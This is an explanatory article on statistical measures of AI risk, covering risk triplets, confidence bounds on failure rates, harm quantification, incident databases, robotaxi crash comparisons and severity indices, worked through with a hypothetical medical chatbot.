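# Statistical Measures of AI Risk and Their Use in Safety Standards

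## Risk, harm and the parts of a risk estimate

A statistical measure of AI risk is a number, given with its uncertainty, for how much harm an AI system may do and how often. Older technologies have had such numbers for decades. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, plotted how often air crashes, dam failures and other man-made accidents kill ten, a hundred or a thousand people. With a number like that, a regulator can set a limit in a safety standard, and someone can measure whether a product stays under it.

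Few such numbers exist for AI so far. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of general-purpose AI that over 100 experts helped shape, found that most risk management in the field is still voluntary. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described the world's frameworks as immature, "with limited quantitative benchmarks".

Some of the difficulty is in defining terms. Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997) that the Society for Risk Analysis, soon after its founding, set up a committee to define "risk". After four years, the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it.

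### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is a realised loss to people, property, institutions or the environment. Engineers have tended to define it more narrowly. The definition in the first edition of ISO/IEC's *Guide 51*, which the two main international standards bodies issue for people who write safety standards, covered physical injury and damage to health or property. IADC's *Harm*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon, gives both the 1999 and 2014 wordings, and the later one omits the word "physical". The omission matters for chatbots because much of the injury they can cause is psychological.

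A hazard is a source of possible harm. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrated the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is the same hazard for everyone but poses a much greater risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat than in the liner Queen Elizabeth. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a similar distinction for AI, using "incidents" for actual harm and "hazards" for potential harm.

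Much current AI safety practice measures hazard rather than risk. Leading developers set capability thresholds, defined by what a model can do, and test their models against them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) objects that capabilities are only the source of risk. For example, a model that can explain how to break into a hospital network is a hazard, but how much risk it adds depends on who has access, what the safeguards stop and how well the hospital defends itself.

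Risk is the range of possible harms, with the probability and severity of each. The EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it as a combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Electropedia, an electrical engineering vocabulary, defines it almost identically in *risk* (2013). ISO 31000, a general management standard, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer Guide 51 for AI safety because it focuses on preventing harm.

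Some harms are also hard to fit into the formula. KIT's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act also refers to risks to fundamental rights, which require qualitative judgement. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, observes that qualitative assessments generally describe a risk with adjectives, as "small" or as bigger than some other risk.

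### Risk as a list of scenarios

The legal wording leaves open what kind of "combination" probability and severity should form. Kaplan and Garrick's answer is the classic one. To ask about a risk, they argued, is to ask three things: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each full answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

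R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A hypothetical chatbot gives medical advice and holds one million conversations a day. A very short list for it might look like this, with every figure made up and all losses in dollars for simplicity.

| Scenario | Probability per conversation | Loss | Probability × loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless alarm: the user pays for a clinic visit | 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $0.20 | 0.0011001 |
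| Delay: an urgent condition goes untreated and needs longer care | 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $0.50 | 0.0001001 |
| Delay that ends in death or permanent injury | 1 in 10 million | $5 million | $0.50 | 0.0000001 |

Expected harm is the average loss over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It equals the sum of the fourth column, E = Σ pᵢxᵢ = $1.20 per conversation, or $1.2 million a day. The scenarios must not overlap, or the sum counts some losses twice. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that the units follow from the inputs, so a probability per year times a loss in euros gives euros per year.

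Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to call this average "the risk". In the table, ordinary delay and fatal delay each contribute 50 cents to the average, but ordinary delay happens a hundred times a day and fatal delay once in ten days, and few people would treat them as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number was "not a big enough concept" and wanted to keep the last column, which gives the probability of a loss of a given size or more. They called this a risk curve. Regulators usually need a single number, though, and tail measures, which average or bound only the worst outcomes, recover some of the information the mean loses.

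Any list of accident scenarios is incomplete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study said they worried only about the accidents nobody had thought of, not the ones it listed. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a row for "other" scenarios and asking what probability to assign it. There is always some evidence about that probability, because no scenario in the row has happened yet, and a long record without one should lower it. This reasoning works better for a reactor that runs for decades on one design than for a chatbot whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months, because part of the chatbot's record describes a system that no longer exists. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) gives a procedure for building the list by sampling the space of hazards systematically before anyone quantifies them.

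Risk also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a Los Angeles man who saw no danger in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. Similarly, a developer who has read the chatbot's logs and a regulator who has not can honestly report different risks for the same product until they share the evidence.

### From a defined harm to a decision

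The probabilities in the table were made up. Getting and using real ones takes five steps: define the harm, observe or test the system, estimate a rate, summarise the result and compare it with a limit. Ziosi and colleagues divide the usual scheme of risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The five steps cover all of these stages except mitigation.

The first step is to define the harm precisely. "Dangerous advice" is too vague to count. A workable definition is that the chatbot tells a user whose described symptoms call for emergency care to wait or to treat the problem at home. The estimand, the exact real-world quantity the study aims to estimate, could then be the share of all the chatbot's conversations with the public in March in which a panel of three emergency doctors would find that this happened. Changing the month, model version or panel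 changes the estimand.

Changing the denominator also changes the failure rate, which is the probability of the defined bad outcome per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use over which harm could occur, measured here by the number of conversations. Suppose doctors read 10,000 conversations, 100 of which involve an emergency, and find three failures, all in emergencies. The failure rate is 0.03% of conversations or 3% of emergencies. Both figures are correct, but a company has an incentive to advertise the lower one.

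The 10,000 conversations should be a random sample from the real logs. Before launch there are no logs, so the doctors would have to test the chatbot on invented patients. This test estimates the failure rate for those patients, and someone then has to argue that real patients are similar.

From the random sample, the estimate is 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day. But luck may have made the sample look better than the chatbot is. An upper confidence bound allows for that, by asking how high the true rate could be before so few failures became a surprise. If the rate were 7.75 in 10,000, the sample would contain 7.75 failures on average, and the Poisson formula for rare events gives the probability of three or fewer as

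e^(−7.75) × (1 + 7.75 + 7.75²/2 + 7.75³/6) ≈ 0.05.

The 95% upper bound is therefore 7.75 in 10,000, or 775 failures a day. Small samples give much looser bounds. A hundred conversations with no failures give a 95% upper bound of just under 3%, or nearly 30,000 failures a day for this chatbot. Kaplan remarked that if none of a hundred laboratory mice falls ill, the experiment rules out some illness rates but does not identify the true one.

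The 95% means that if many teams each drew their own sample and did this calculation, at least 95% of their bounds would lie above the true rate. Saying that this chatbot's rate has a 95% probability of being below 7.75 in 10,000 is a different claim, and one that Kaplan and Garrick wanted to be able to make. They used "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of belief given the evidence, and they connected the two with Bayes' theorem, which updates a prior belief in the light of data. With a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the Bayesian bound here is also about 7.75 in 10,000, but it could be quite different with a prior based on experience of other chatbots. Neither calculation accounts for a sample that misses some group of users, or for doctors who misjudge what they read.

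Summarising converts the failure rate into an estimate of harm. Many users will ignore bad advice. If a third of them follow it and suffer a harmful delay, 3 failures in 10,000 conversations lead to 1 harm in 10,000, the figure in the table, and the expected loss is 50 cents per conversation. The same calculation with the upper bound on the failure rate gives $1.29, but this still treats the one-third as exactly known, when in practice it would be uncertain.

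The last step needs a risk threshold, a limit that somebody has decided to accept. Suppose it is 5 failures in 10,000 conversations. The estimate of 3 is below the threshold and the upper bound of 7.75 is above it, so the rule has to specify which figure to compare with the threshold. If it specifies the upper bound, the developer can test more conversations. With 12 failures in 40,000 conversations, the estimated rate is the same, but the upper bound falls to about 4.9 in 10,000 and the chatbot passes.

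### Prescribing a process or a result

A limit of this kind prescribes an outcome. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) gives the example of refrigerators, for which US law sets the maximum electricity use per year by capacity. AI rules mostly prescribe a process instead. The risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, offers steps for organisations to follow and is explicitly not a checklist for certifying compliance. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep identifying, evaluating and reducing risks throughout the system's life, but it sets no maximum failure rate of its own. New York City's law on hiring algorithms is somewhere in between. It requires an outside auditor to measure bias and the result to be made public, but it sets no limit on how much bias is allowed.

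*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) defends the process approach, which it calls management-based regulation. Each firm must write a plan to find and control its own risks, carry it out, check the results and revise the plan, and auditors may inspect the work. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI systems, their uses and their harms are too varied and change too fast for uniform performance tests. They also cite evidence from other fields that toxic air pollution was lower in US states with prevention-planning laws and that foodborne illnesses fell after food-safety planning became compulsory.

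*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues against performance standards but accepts that they might well suit a general-purpose model that a firm uses for one narrow job, such as taking patient information and responding with medical advice. They work less well when people use the model for more than that job, because a standard covers only the problems that the regulator foresaw. For example, a restaurant's ordering assistant seems harmless, but it can become dangerous when customers ask it about life-threatening allergens. Firms can also learn to score well on a test without becoming much safer.

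These are good reasons not to expect one number for a whole general-purpose model, but weaker reasons for doing without numbers. The evidence that planning rules work in other fields consists of measurements of emissions and cases of illness, and a firm that must "check" its plan needs something to check it against. For a product with a fixed purpose, like the chatbot, a measured limit looks feasible, and a process rule can be added to cover what the limit leaves out.

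### What a risk metric should satisfy

Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, all at IBM, argued early on for adding measurement to these process rules. They pictured an assessor examining a finished model without knowing how its makers built it, much as a home inspector examines a house. They listed five dimensions for which computable metrics already existed or were under development: performance, fairness, privacy, robustness to attack and explainability. They also named five properties that any metric should have, which the chatbot can illustrate.

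| Property | What it requires | How a chatbot metric could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The same value for an unchanged system, whoever measures it | Two panels of doctors read the same logs and count three failures and nine |
| Valid | The metric captures the thing of interest | Test patients describe symptoms in textbook language, and real users do not |
| Significant | A difference in value means a difference in risk | A rival fails four times in 10,000 instead of three, which is well within chance |
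| Applicable | The metric works across different types of model | It needs internal data that an older, rule-based symptom checker does not have |
| Monotonic | An improved system gets a better score | It counts complaints, and a new button for reporting errors brings in more of them |

Validity, which social scientists call construct validity, is probably the hardest of these to establish, because no amount of extra data will supply it.

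A summary score that merges several metrics must also be understandable to its readers, show how each part contributed, and give more weight to whatever matters more in the particular case. Piorkowski and colleagues were wary of such scores. They noted that news reports of opinion polls tend to drop the margin of error, and that a risk score could lose its caveats in the same way.

Other difficulties concern the assessment as a whole. Someone has to choose which metrics to use, and there were more than 70 for fairness alone. Regulators and business owners want different summaries of the same results. An assessor needs at least to send inputs to the model and see its outputs, which may require access through a company's firewall. A fixed set of metrics lets buyers compare systems, but it can include tests that are irrelevant to some of them. A model that spots factory defects, for example,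 does not need a test for fairness between people.

Piorkowski and colleagues proposed no acceptable values for any of their metrics, and they expected technology, case law and national culture to determine those values over time. The larger gap is that the metrics include neither exposure nor severity, because they are designed to need only the model and its data. A chatbot that fails 3 times in 10,000 therefore gets the same score whether it has a hundred conversations a day or a million.

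## Counting harms and scoring how severe they are

Severity is hard to add to such a score because the size of a loss depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the medical chatbot tells a man with chest pain to rest at home, and he ends up with a damaged heart. He is much worse off than a man who went straight to hospital, but he may be no worse off than he would have been without the chatbot, because he might have stayed in bed anyway.

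### Harm as a shortfall from a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure harm against a default utility. Utility is a number for how well things turn out for someone, and the default is roughly the level that the person could reasonably expect. Suppose that an action, rather than some alternative, causes outcome o rather than outcome o′. The harm is then

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

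where u(o) is the utility of what happened, u(o′) is the utility of what the alternative would have brought, and d is the default. If there were several alternatives, the one that gives the largest figure counts. If the action did not cause the outcome, the harm is zero.

Tipping at a restaurant is one example. Alice's bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so d = 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 rather than 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19, because she could not have left $20. If she has $30 and leaves $20, the harm is zero, even though $30 would have given the waiter more utility, so minimising harm is different from maximising utility.

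Suppose that for the man with chest pain, full recovery has a utility of 1 and a damaged heart has a utility of 0.6. If the default is full recovery, the chatbot's advice did 0.4 of harm. If the default is what would have happened without the chatbot, and he would have stayed in bed and had the same heart damage, d is 0.6 and the harm is zero. Richens, Beard and Thompson had earlier proposed a default of this second kind, which compares the outcome with that of a default action such as giving no treatment. Beckers and colleagues object that, by this measure, a doctor who never treated anyone would do no harm.

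The choice matters even when everyone agrees on how many people die. In another of their examples, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the others, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 die under either treatment. Richens and colleagues count no harm from Treatment 1 and 100 harmed patients from Treatment 2, since half of the people it kills would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues count 160 harmed patients from Treatment 1, because 80% of the 200 who die on it would have survived on Treatment 2. They count 200 from Treatment 2, because the treatment itself caused all 200 deaths.

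The figure of 160 depends on the assumption that a patient's response to one treatment is independent of their response to the other. No trial can check this, because a patient who dies on one treatment cannot then be given the other. Counting deaths requires no such assumption, which is a good reason for a standard to start from observable outcomes and add a comparison afterwards. The comparison is still necessary, and its default depends on the question. Good care is a suitable default for judging whether a product failed its user, while having no product is suitable for judging whether the public is better off with it. A regulator could reasonably ask either question, but the standard should state which.

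### Adding harm across people

The obvious way to measure harm to a population is to add up each person's expected harm. This counts a unit of harm the same no matter who bears it. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Under one policy, the 1,000 all belong to one poor minority, and under the other, they are picked by chance. The sums are equal, but most people would object more to the first policy.

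One remedy is to list in advance the groups that a policy must not single out, and to penalize policies that do. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount β, the measure adds a penalty of α to the policy's total harm. If α is large enough, a policy that keeps every listed group within this limit always scores better than one that does not. The formula is simple, but α, β and the list of groups are all political choices, and the penalty does not protect groups left off the list.

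Small probabilities cause a different problem. The philosopher Alastair Norcross compared one premature death, five million moderate headaches, and five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Most people think the death is worse than any number of headaches. They also seem to think the headaches are worse than the risk, since they will drive to a shop for painkillers despite the small chance of a fatal crash. Yet if the risk comes from poisonous gas drifting over a city, they think it is worse than the single death, which makes their ranking circular.

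Beckers and colleagues avoid the circularity by replacing each probability p with a weight w(p). People give the risk of driving almost no weight, because they have learned from experience to ignore it, and give too much weight to a frightening new risk such as gas. The weighted harms then differ although the probabilities are the same. This is a convincing description of how people react, but a risky rule for regulators. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 2001, and that the net effect was a significant increase in deaths. AI is also a new and frightening risk, and a standard based on the public's weights could lead to the same mistake. It seems safer to use unweighted probabilities and report the harm to particular groups alongside the total.

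### Units of harm

Utility has no natural unit, so practical work uses something countable. Deaths are the easiest to count and verify, but counting only deaths leaves out nonfatal harms.

Health-adjusted life years also cover illness, and there are two main versions. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures lost health. It adds the years of life lost to early death to the years lived in poor health, each weighted from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) measures the health people have, so its weights are reversed, from 1 for full health to 0 for death.

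Expressing harms in money lets analysts compare them with costs and property damage. Economists usually value a death by what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Rich people can pay more, so analysts generally use one average figure for everyone.

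The choice of unit can change which harms take priority, as three invented cases show. The calculations count healthy years lost in the same way as DALYs. They assume a weight of 0.24 for serious anxiety, $10 million for each death, and $2,000 in treatment and lost pay for each anxious person.

| Case | Deaths | Healthy years lost | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-year-old with 50 healthy years ahead dies | 1 | 50 | $10 million |
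| An 85-year-old with 6 healthy years ahead dies | 1 | 6 | $10 million |
| 1,000 people suffer serious anxiety for a month | 0 | 20 | $2 million |

Counted in life years, the anxiety is worse than the death of the 85-year-old. In deaths or money it comes last.

These units don't suit a wrongful arrest, a leaked medical record or a fake video of a candidate, so databases use ordered grades for such harms. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reported incidents for ten types of harm on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), adapted from a taxonomy by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The grades only rank severity, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

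People also disagree about grades. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately graded 10 incidents for all ten types of harm. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31, which counts as "fair" on the usual scale. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. The measure penalises a gap of three grades nine times as heavily as a gap of one. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the grades are the same, so the reviewers may have agreed better than the 0.31 suggests.

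A language model assigns the tracker's grades because there are too many reports for people to read. Several of the models that MIT tested agreed with the reviewers' joint verdict at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but the reviewers' agreement was low, with a score of 0.31.

### Why incident counts are not rates

The tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that opened in November 2020. By 2025 the database held more than 1,200 harms and near misses, according to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, and editors had added 279 of them since the start of that year. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* states that the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. This growth does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous.

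The number of entries is really a product:

entries = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that someone records × entries per recorded harm

Suppose the medical chatbot has 100 million conversations in its first year and harms the user in one of every 100,000, and that the press reports 1% of these cases. The database gains 10 entries from 1,000 harms. In the second year the chatbot has 400 million conversations, an update halves the rate of harm, and journalists who now know about the problem report 3% of cases. The database gains 60 entries from 2,000 harms, so the count has risen sixfold even though the rate has halved. If each second-year case is entered twice because two newspapers covered it, the count has risen twelvefold.

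A public database usually records the number of reported incidents but not how much each system is used, which distorts comparisons between companies. TIME reported that incident records name the major AI companies most often, which it found unsurprising given their market share.

Reporting is also selective. News coverage is skewed towards sudden, dramatic events described in English and misses harms that build up slowly or are spread thinly over many people. Companies know the most about their own failures, but according to an essay published by the AI Incident Database, liability law discourages them from disclosing those failures because people could use a list of harms to sue them. Even when an incident is reported, the facts may be unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, concluded that some uncertainty about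 cause, extent and severity is unavoidable.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to analyze such records using ideas from epidemiology. The analyst first sets a question of the form "among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events happened in this period?", then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has grown. For example, the analyst classifies the trend as "mitigating" if exposure is rising and harm per unit of exposure is falling, and as "escalating" if both are rising. The analyst should abstain when the evidence is too weak to establish even the order of magnitude.

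In their main example, they asked in how many conversations in 2024 and in 2025 a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, a US user who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They used a language model to search the OECD's collection of news reports and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

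The AI Incident Database had a different problem. It had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the model's estimate of the harms in them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two general entries, one of them about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their own estimates from OpenAI's data and estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often different models respond badly in difficult conversations of this kind.

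| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The total rose while the rate fell, which shows why the denominator matters, but the rates are uncertain. They come from one company's results on difficult conversations, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to all conversations of this kind and to every company's chatbot. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, their simulation gave "mitigating" a probability of only 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". The table also counts failures, meaning bad responses, and nobody knows how many of the 4 million led to an injury.

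An advantage of comparing two years is that if a database misses 95% of cases in both, the error cancels out of the trend. But the share of missed cases can change, for example if a famous lawsuit in the second year makes journalists look harder. The method also works poorly for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not disclose how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

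### Self-driving cars, where the denominator is known

Most of these problems don't arise with self-driving cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company, knows how far its cars have driven, US rules require it to report crashes, and police records show how often people crash in the same cities. Waymo's latest comparison covers about 271 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off (357 fewer).

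If 55 crashes are 95% of the expected number, the expected number is about 58, and Waymo had about 3.

| Crash type | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Rate per million miles, human and Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 0.21 and 0.01 |
| Any airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 1.60 and 0.29 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though three crashes is a small number. The upper bound of 7.75 calculated for the chatbot's three failures also applies to three crashes, and 7.75 crashes would still be about 87% below the human figure, if that figure is right.

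Most of the design work goes into the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, built its benchmarks from state mileage data and police-reported crashes and compared eleven groups of crash types separately. Waymo counts every crash regardless of who was at fault, which avoids disputes about fault. It draws its benchmarks from the places where it operates, and an earlier edition of the comparison restricted them to surface streets because a human average that included quiet rural motorways would not be a fair comparison for city driving. Waymo (2025) also publishes data files so that outsiders can repeat the analysis.

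The comparison still has weaknesses. The company chose the methods and has an interest in the result. People do not report every minor bump to the police, so the comparison is more reliable for serious crashes than for small ones. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and a city might prefer to compare robotaxis with sober professionals. The software also changed during those 271 million miles, so the rate is an average over many versions.

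Results from a single city establish little when they cover few miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's figures for Atlanta, where the company had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries and an average driver covering the same miles would have had about 1.2. With 1.2 crashes expected, average human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time (e^(−1.2)).

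A chatbot company could easily publish how many conversations it hosts, which is its equivalent of miles driven, but the harms needed to calculate a rate are harder to count. A car crash leaves wreckage and usually a police report, but when a user follows bad medical advice and gets worse at home, neither the company nor the hospital may ever connect the illness to the advice. There is often no human benchmark either, because nobody records how often friends and relatives give bad medical advice.

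### Scoring the severity of recorded incidents

Some researchers have sought measures that need no denominator. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) proposed AIH, a severity score that uses only the order of the grades. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) applied AIH to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker and added a concentration index. Giudici also helped develop the SAFE metrics, which score AI systems themselves.

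Each incident in the tracker's data has 30 ratings, one for each of ten types of harm along each of three pathways. Direct harm comes straight from the incident, indirect harm follows from it, and inferred harm is what the rater deduces from the description. The ratings in the data run from 0 to 5.

To compute AIH for one type of harm and one pathway, sort the incidents from the lowest rating to the highest. Let m be the number of levels, here six, and let F_k be the share of incidents at or below the k-th level. AIH is the area under the line that joins the points (F_k, k/m), starting from (0, 0). A slice that contains a share f_k of the incidents adds f_k × (2k − 1)/(2m) to the area. Since a rating of 0 is level 1, a rating of 1 is level 2 and so on, the sum simplifies to

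AIH = (average rating + 0.5) / 6

Suppose that out of ten incidents, eight are rated 1, one is rated 3 and one is rated 5. The average rating is 1.6 and AIH is 0.35. AIH would be 0.25 if all ten were rated 1, and about 0.92 if all ten were rated 5.

AIH averages severity ratings, so it gives the step from 1 to 2 the same weight as the step from 4 to 5, even though its supposed appeal is that it avoids inventing distances between grades. A hundred incidents all rated 2 get an AIH of 0.417, and so do 75 negligible incidents plus 25 catastrophic ones. Vei and colleagues note that AIH is a linear transformation of the Criticality Index, a measure from cyber-risk research that averages ranks.

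The index of concentration builds on the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The Gini index is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one person earns nearly everything. It is calculated from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. Giudici and colleagues used the Lorenz zonoid, a version of the curve for data with several variables, to treat the three pathways together.

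Each type of harm has a table with five rows, for grades 1 to 5, and three columns, for the pathways. Each cell holds the number of incidents with that grade and pathway. Every possible set of rows gives a point, whose coordinates are the set's share of the five rows and its share of each column's total. The zonoid is the smallest convex shape that contains all these points. If the incidents were spread evenly over the five grades, the zonoid would be a straight line, and it gets fatter as the spread becomes less even.

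The distance-Gini index expresses the unevenness as a single number:

R = 1/(2dn²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ √( Σₛ ((aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)/āₛ)² )

Here n is the number of rows (5), d is the number of columns (3), aᵢₛ is the number of incidents in row i and column s, and āₛ is the average of column s. The formula gives the average distance between the counts for every pair of grades. Giudici and colleagues also calculated an index from volumes, which ranks the ten types of harm in nearly the same order.

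| Type of harm | Direct AIH | Average direct rating it implies | Distance-Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.3592 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 | 0.3701 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 1.37 | 0.3784 |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.3909 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 1.33 | 0.3870 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 1.14 | 0.4196 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.4377 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 1.06 | 0.4500 |
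| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.4612 |

Environmental harm has the lowest direct severity and the highest Gini index. Ranking the harms by Gini index almost exactly reverses their ranking by direct severity, and the only exceptions are financial harm and differential treatment.

The reason is easy to see in an extreme case. Suppose that all N incidents have the same grade on all three pathways. One row of the table then holds N in every column and the other four rows hold zeros. Each column's average is N/5, so the full row differs from an empty one by 5 averages in each column, and the distance between them is √(25 + 25 + 25) = 5√3. There are 8 ordered pairs of a full and an empty row, and the other pairs have a distance of zero. The index is therefore

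R = (8 × 5√3) / (2 × 3 × 25) = 0.8/√3 ≈ 0.462

The value for environmental harm, 0.4612, is almost identical to the 0.462 that the index would give if every incident had the same grade, so nearly every incident does. The index cannot show which grade that is. It would be 0.462 whether every incident were negligible or every incident were catastrophic, because swapping the rows of the table leaves the distances unchanged. The AIH of 0.2499 indicates that the grade is 1, since a rating of 1 for every incident gives 0.25. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* confirms that only one incident in its database has a direct environmental rating above 1.

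Giudici and colleagues warn that high values "do not by themselves indicate greater absolute severity", but suggest that the categories with the highest Gini values (environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harm) may deserve closer attention in setting priorities. The index does not support this suggestion. In these data, a high value means that almost every incident was minor in that respect, which is, if anything, a reason to give the category lower priority.

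The database collects separate events from the news, which leaves out a data centre's use of electricity and water over several years, so its figures do not show that AI does little harm to the environment. The average for physical harm, 1.14, can also understate serious harm. It covers all 1,498 incidents, including hundreds about fraud or fake images in which nobody could have been physically hurt, so a small number of deaths barely changes it.

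The raw distribution of ratings would be more useful than either score. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 and 10 are rated 5. A regulator would want to read about those ten first, but can't tell from an AIH of 0.3063 that they exist.

### A verified public record

Better formulas cannot fix flaws in the records. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, an opinion article published by the Wharton School in November, Esmer and Ozel (2026) argue for a standardised and independently verified system to track AI's harms. They wrote it while Washington was debating whether to slow AI development, and they think the debate should be about measurement instead.

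Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, had called for independent incident reporting a month earlier, in response to New York's new rules. They worry that harm can also come from models the leading companies don't control. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer has logs of what such a model does, so a system that relied on developers' reports would not record it.

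Standardisation would deal with duplicates and vague definitions, and verification would help with entries whose facts are in doubt. Whoever runs a register would still have to decide whether to count near misses. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. Near misses are useful to learn from, but adding them to the same total as injuries would make the count even harder to interpret.

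The register would also need exposure data, which incident reports do not contain. The robotaxi comparison works because Waymo publishes its mileage and states publish everyone else's. The equivalent for chatbots would be monthly conversation counts by type of use, which only the companies currently have.

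## Estimating failure rates from tests

Before launch, a chatbot's developer has to estimate its failure rate from tests. A good model will often pass all of them, but its true failure rate could still be well above zero. The fewer tests the developer runs, the higher that rate could be.

### What a clean test can establish

Suppose the medical chatbot answers 10,000 test questions without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, a run of n clean tests has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

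(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 10,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. At a million conversations a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 300 failures a day.

The usual error bar is misleading when no tests fail. If a share s of n tests fail, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is √(s(1 − s)/n), which is zero when s is zero. An analyst could therefore wrongly report a failure rate of 0% with no uncertainty.

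Showing by testing alone that a harm is rare takes a very large number of tests. The hypothetical risk table for this chatbot put the rate of fatal delay at 1 in 10 million conversations. To show that the rate is no higher, the developer would need to run about 30 million tests without a single fatal delay, which is as many conversations as the chatbot has in a month.

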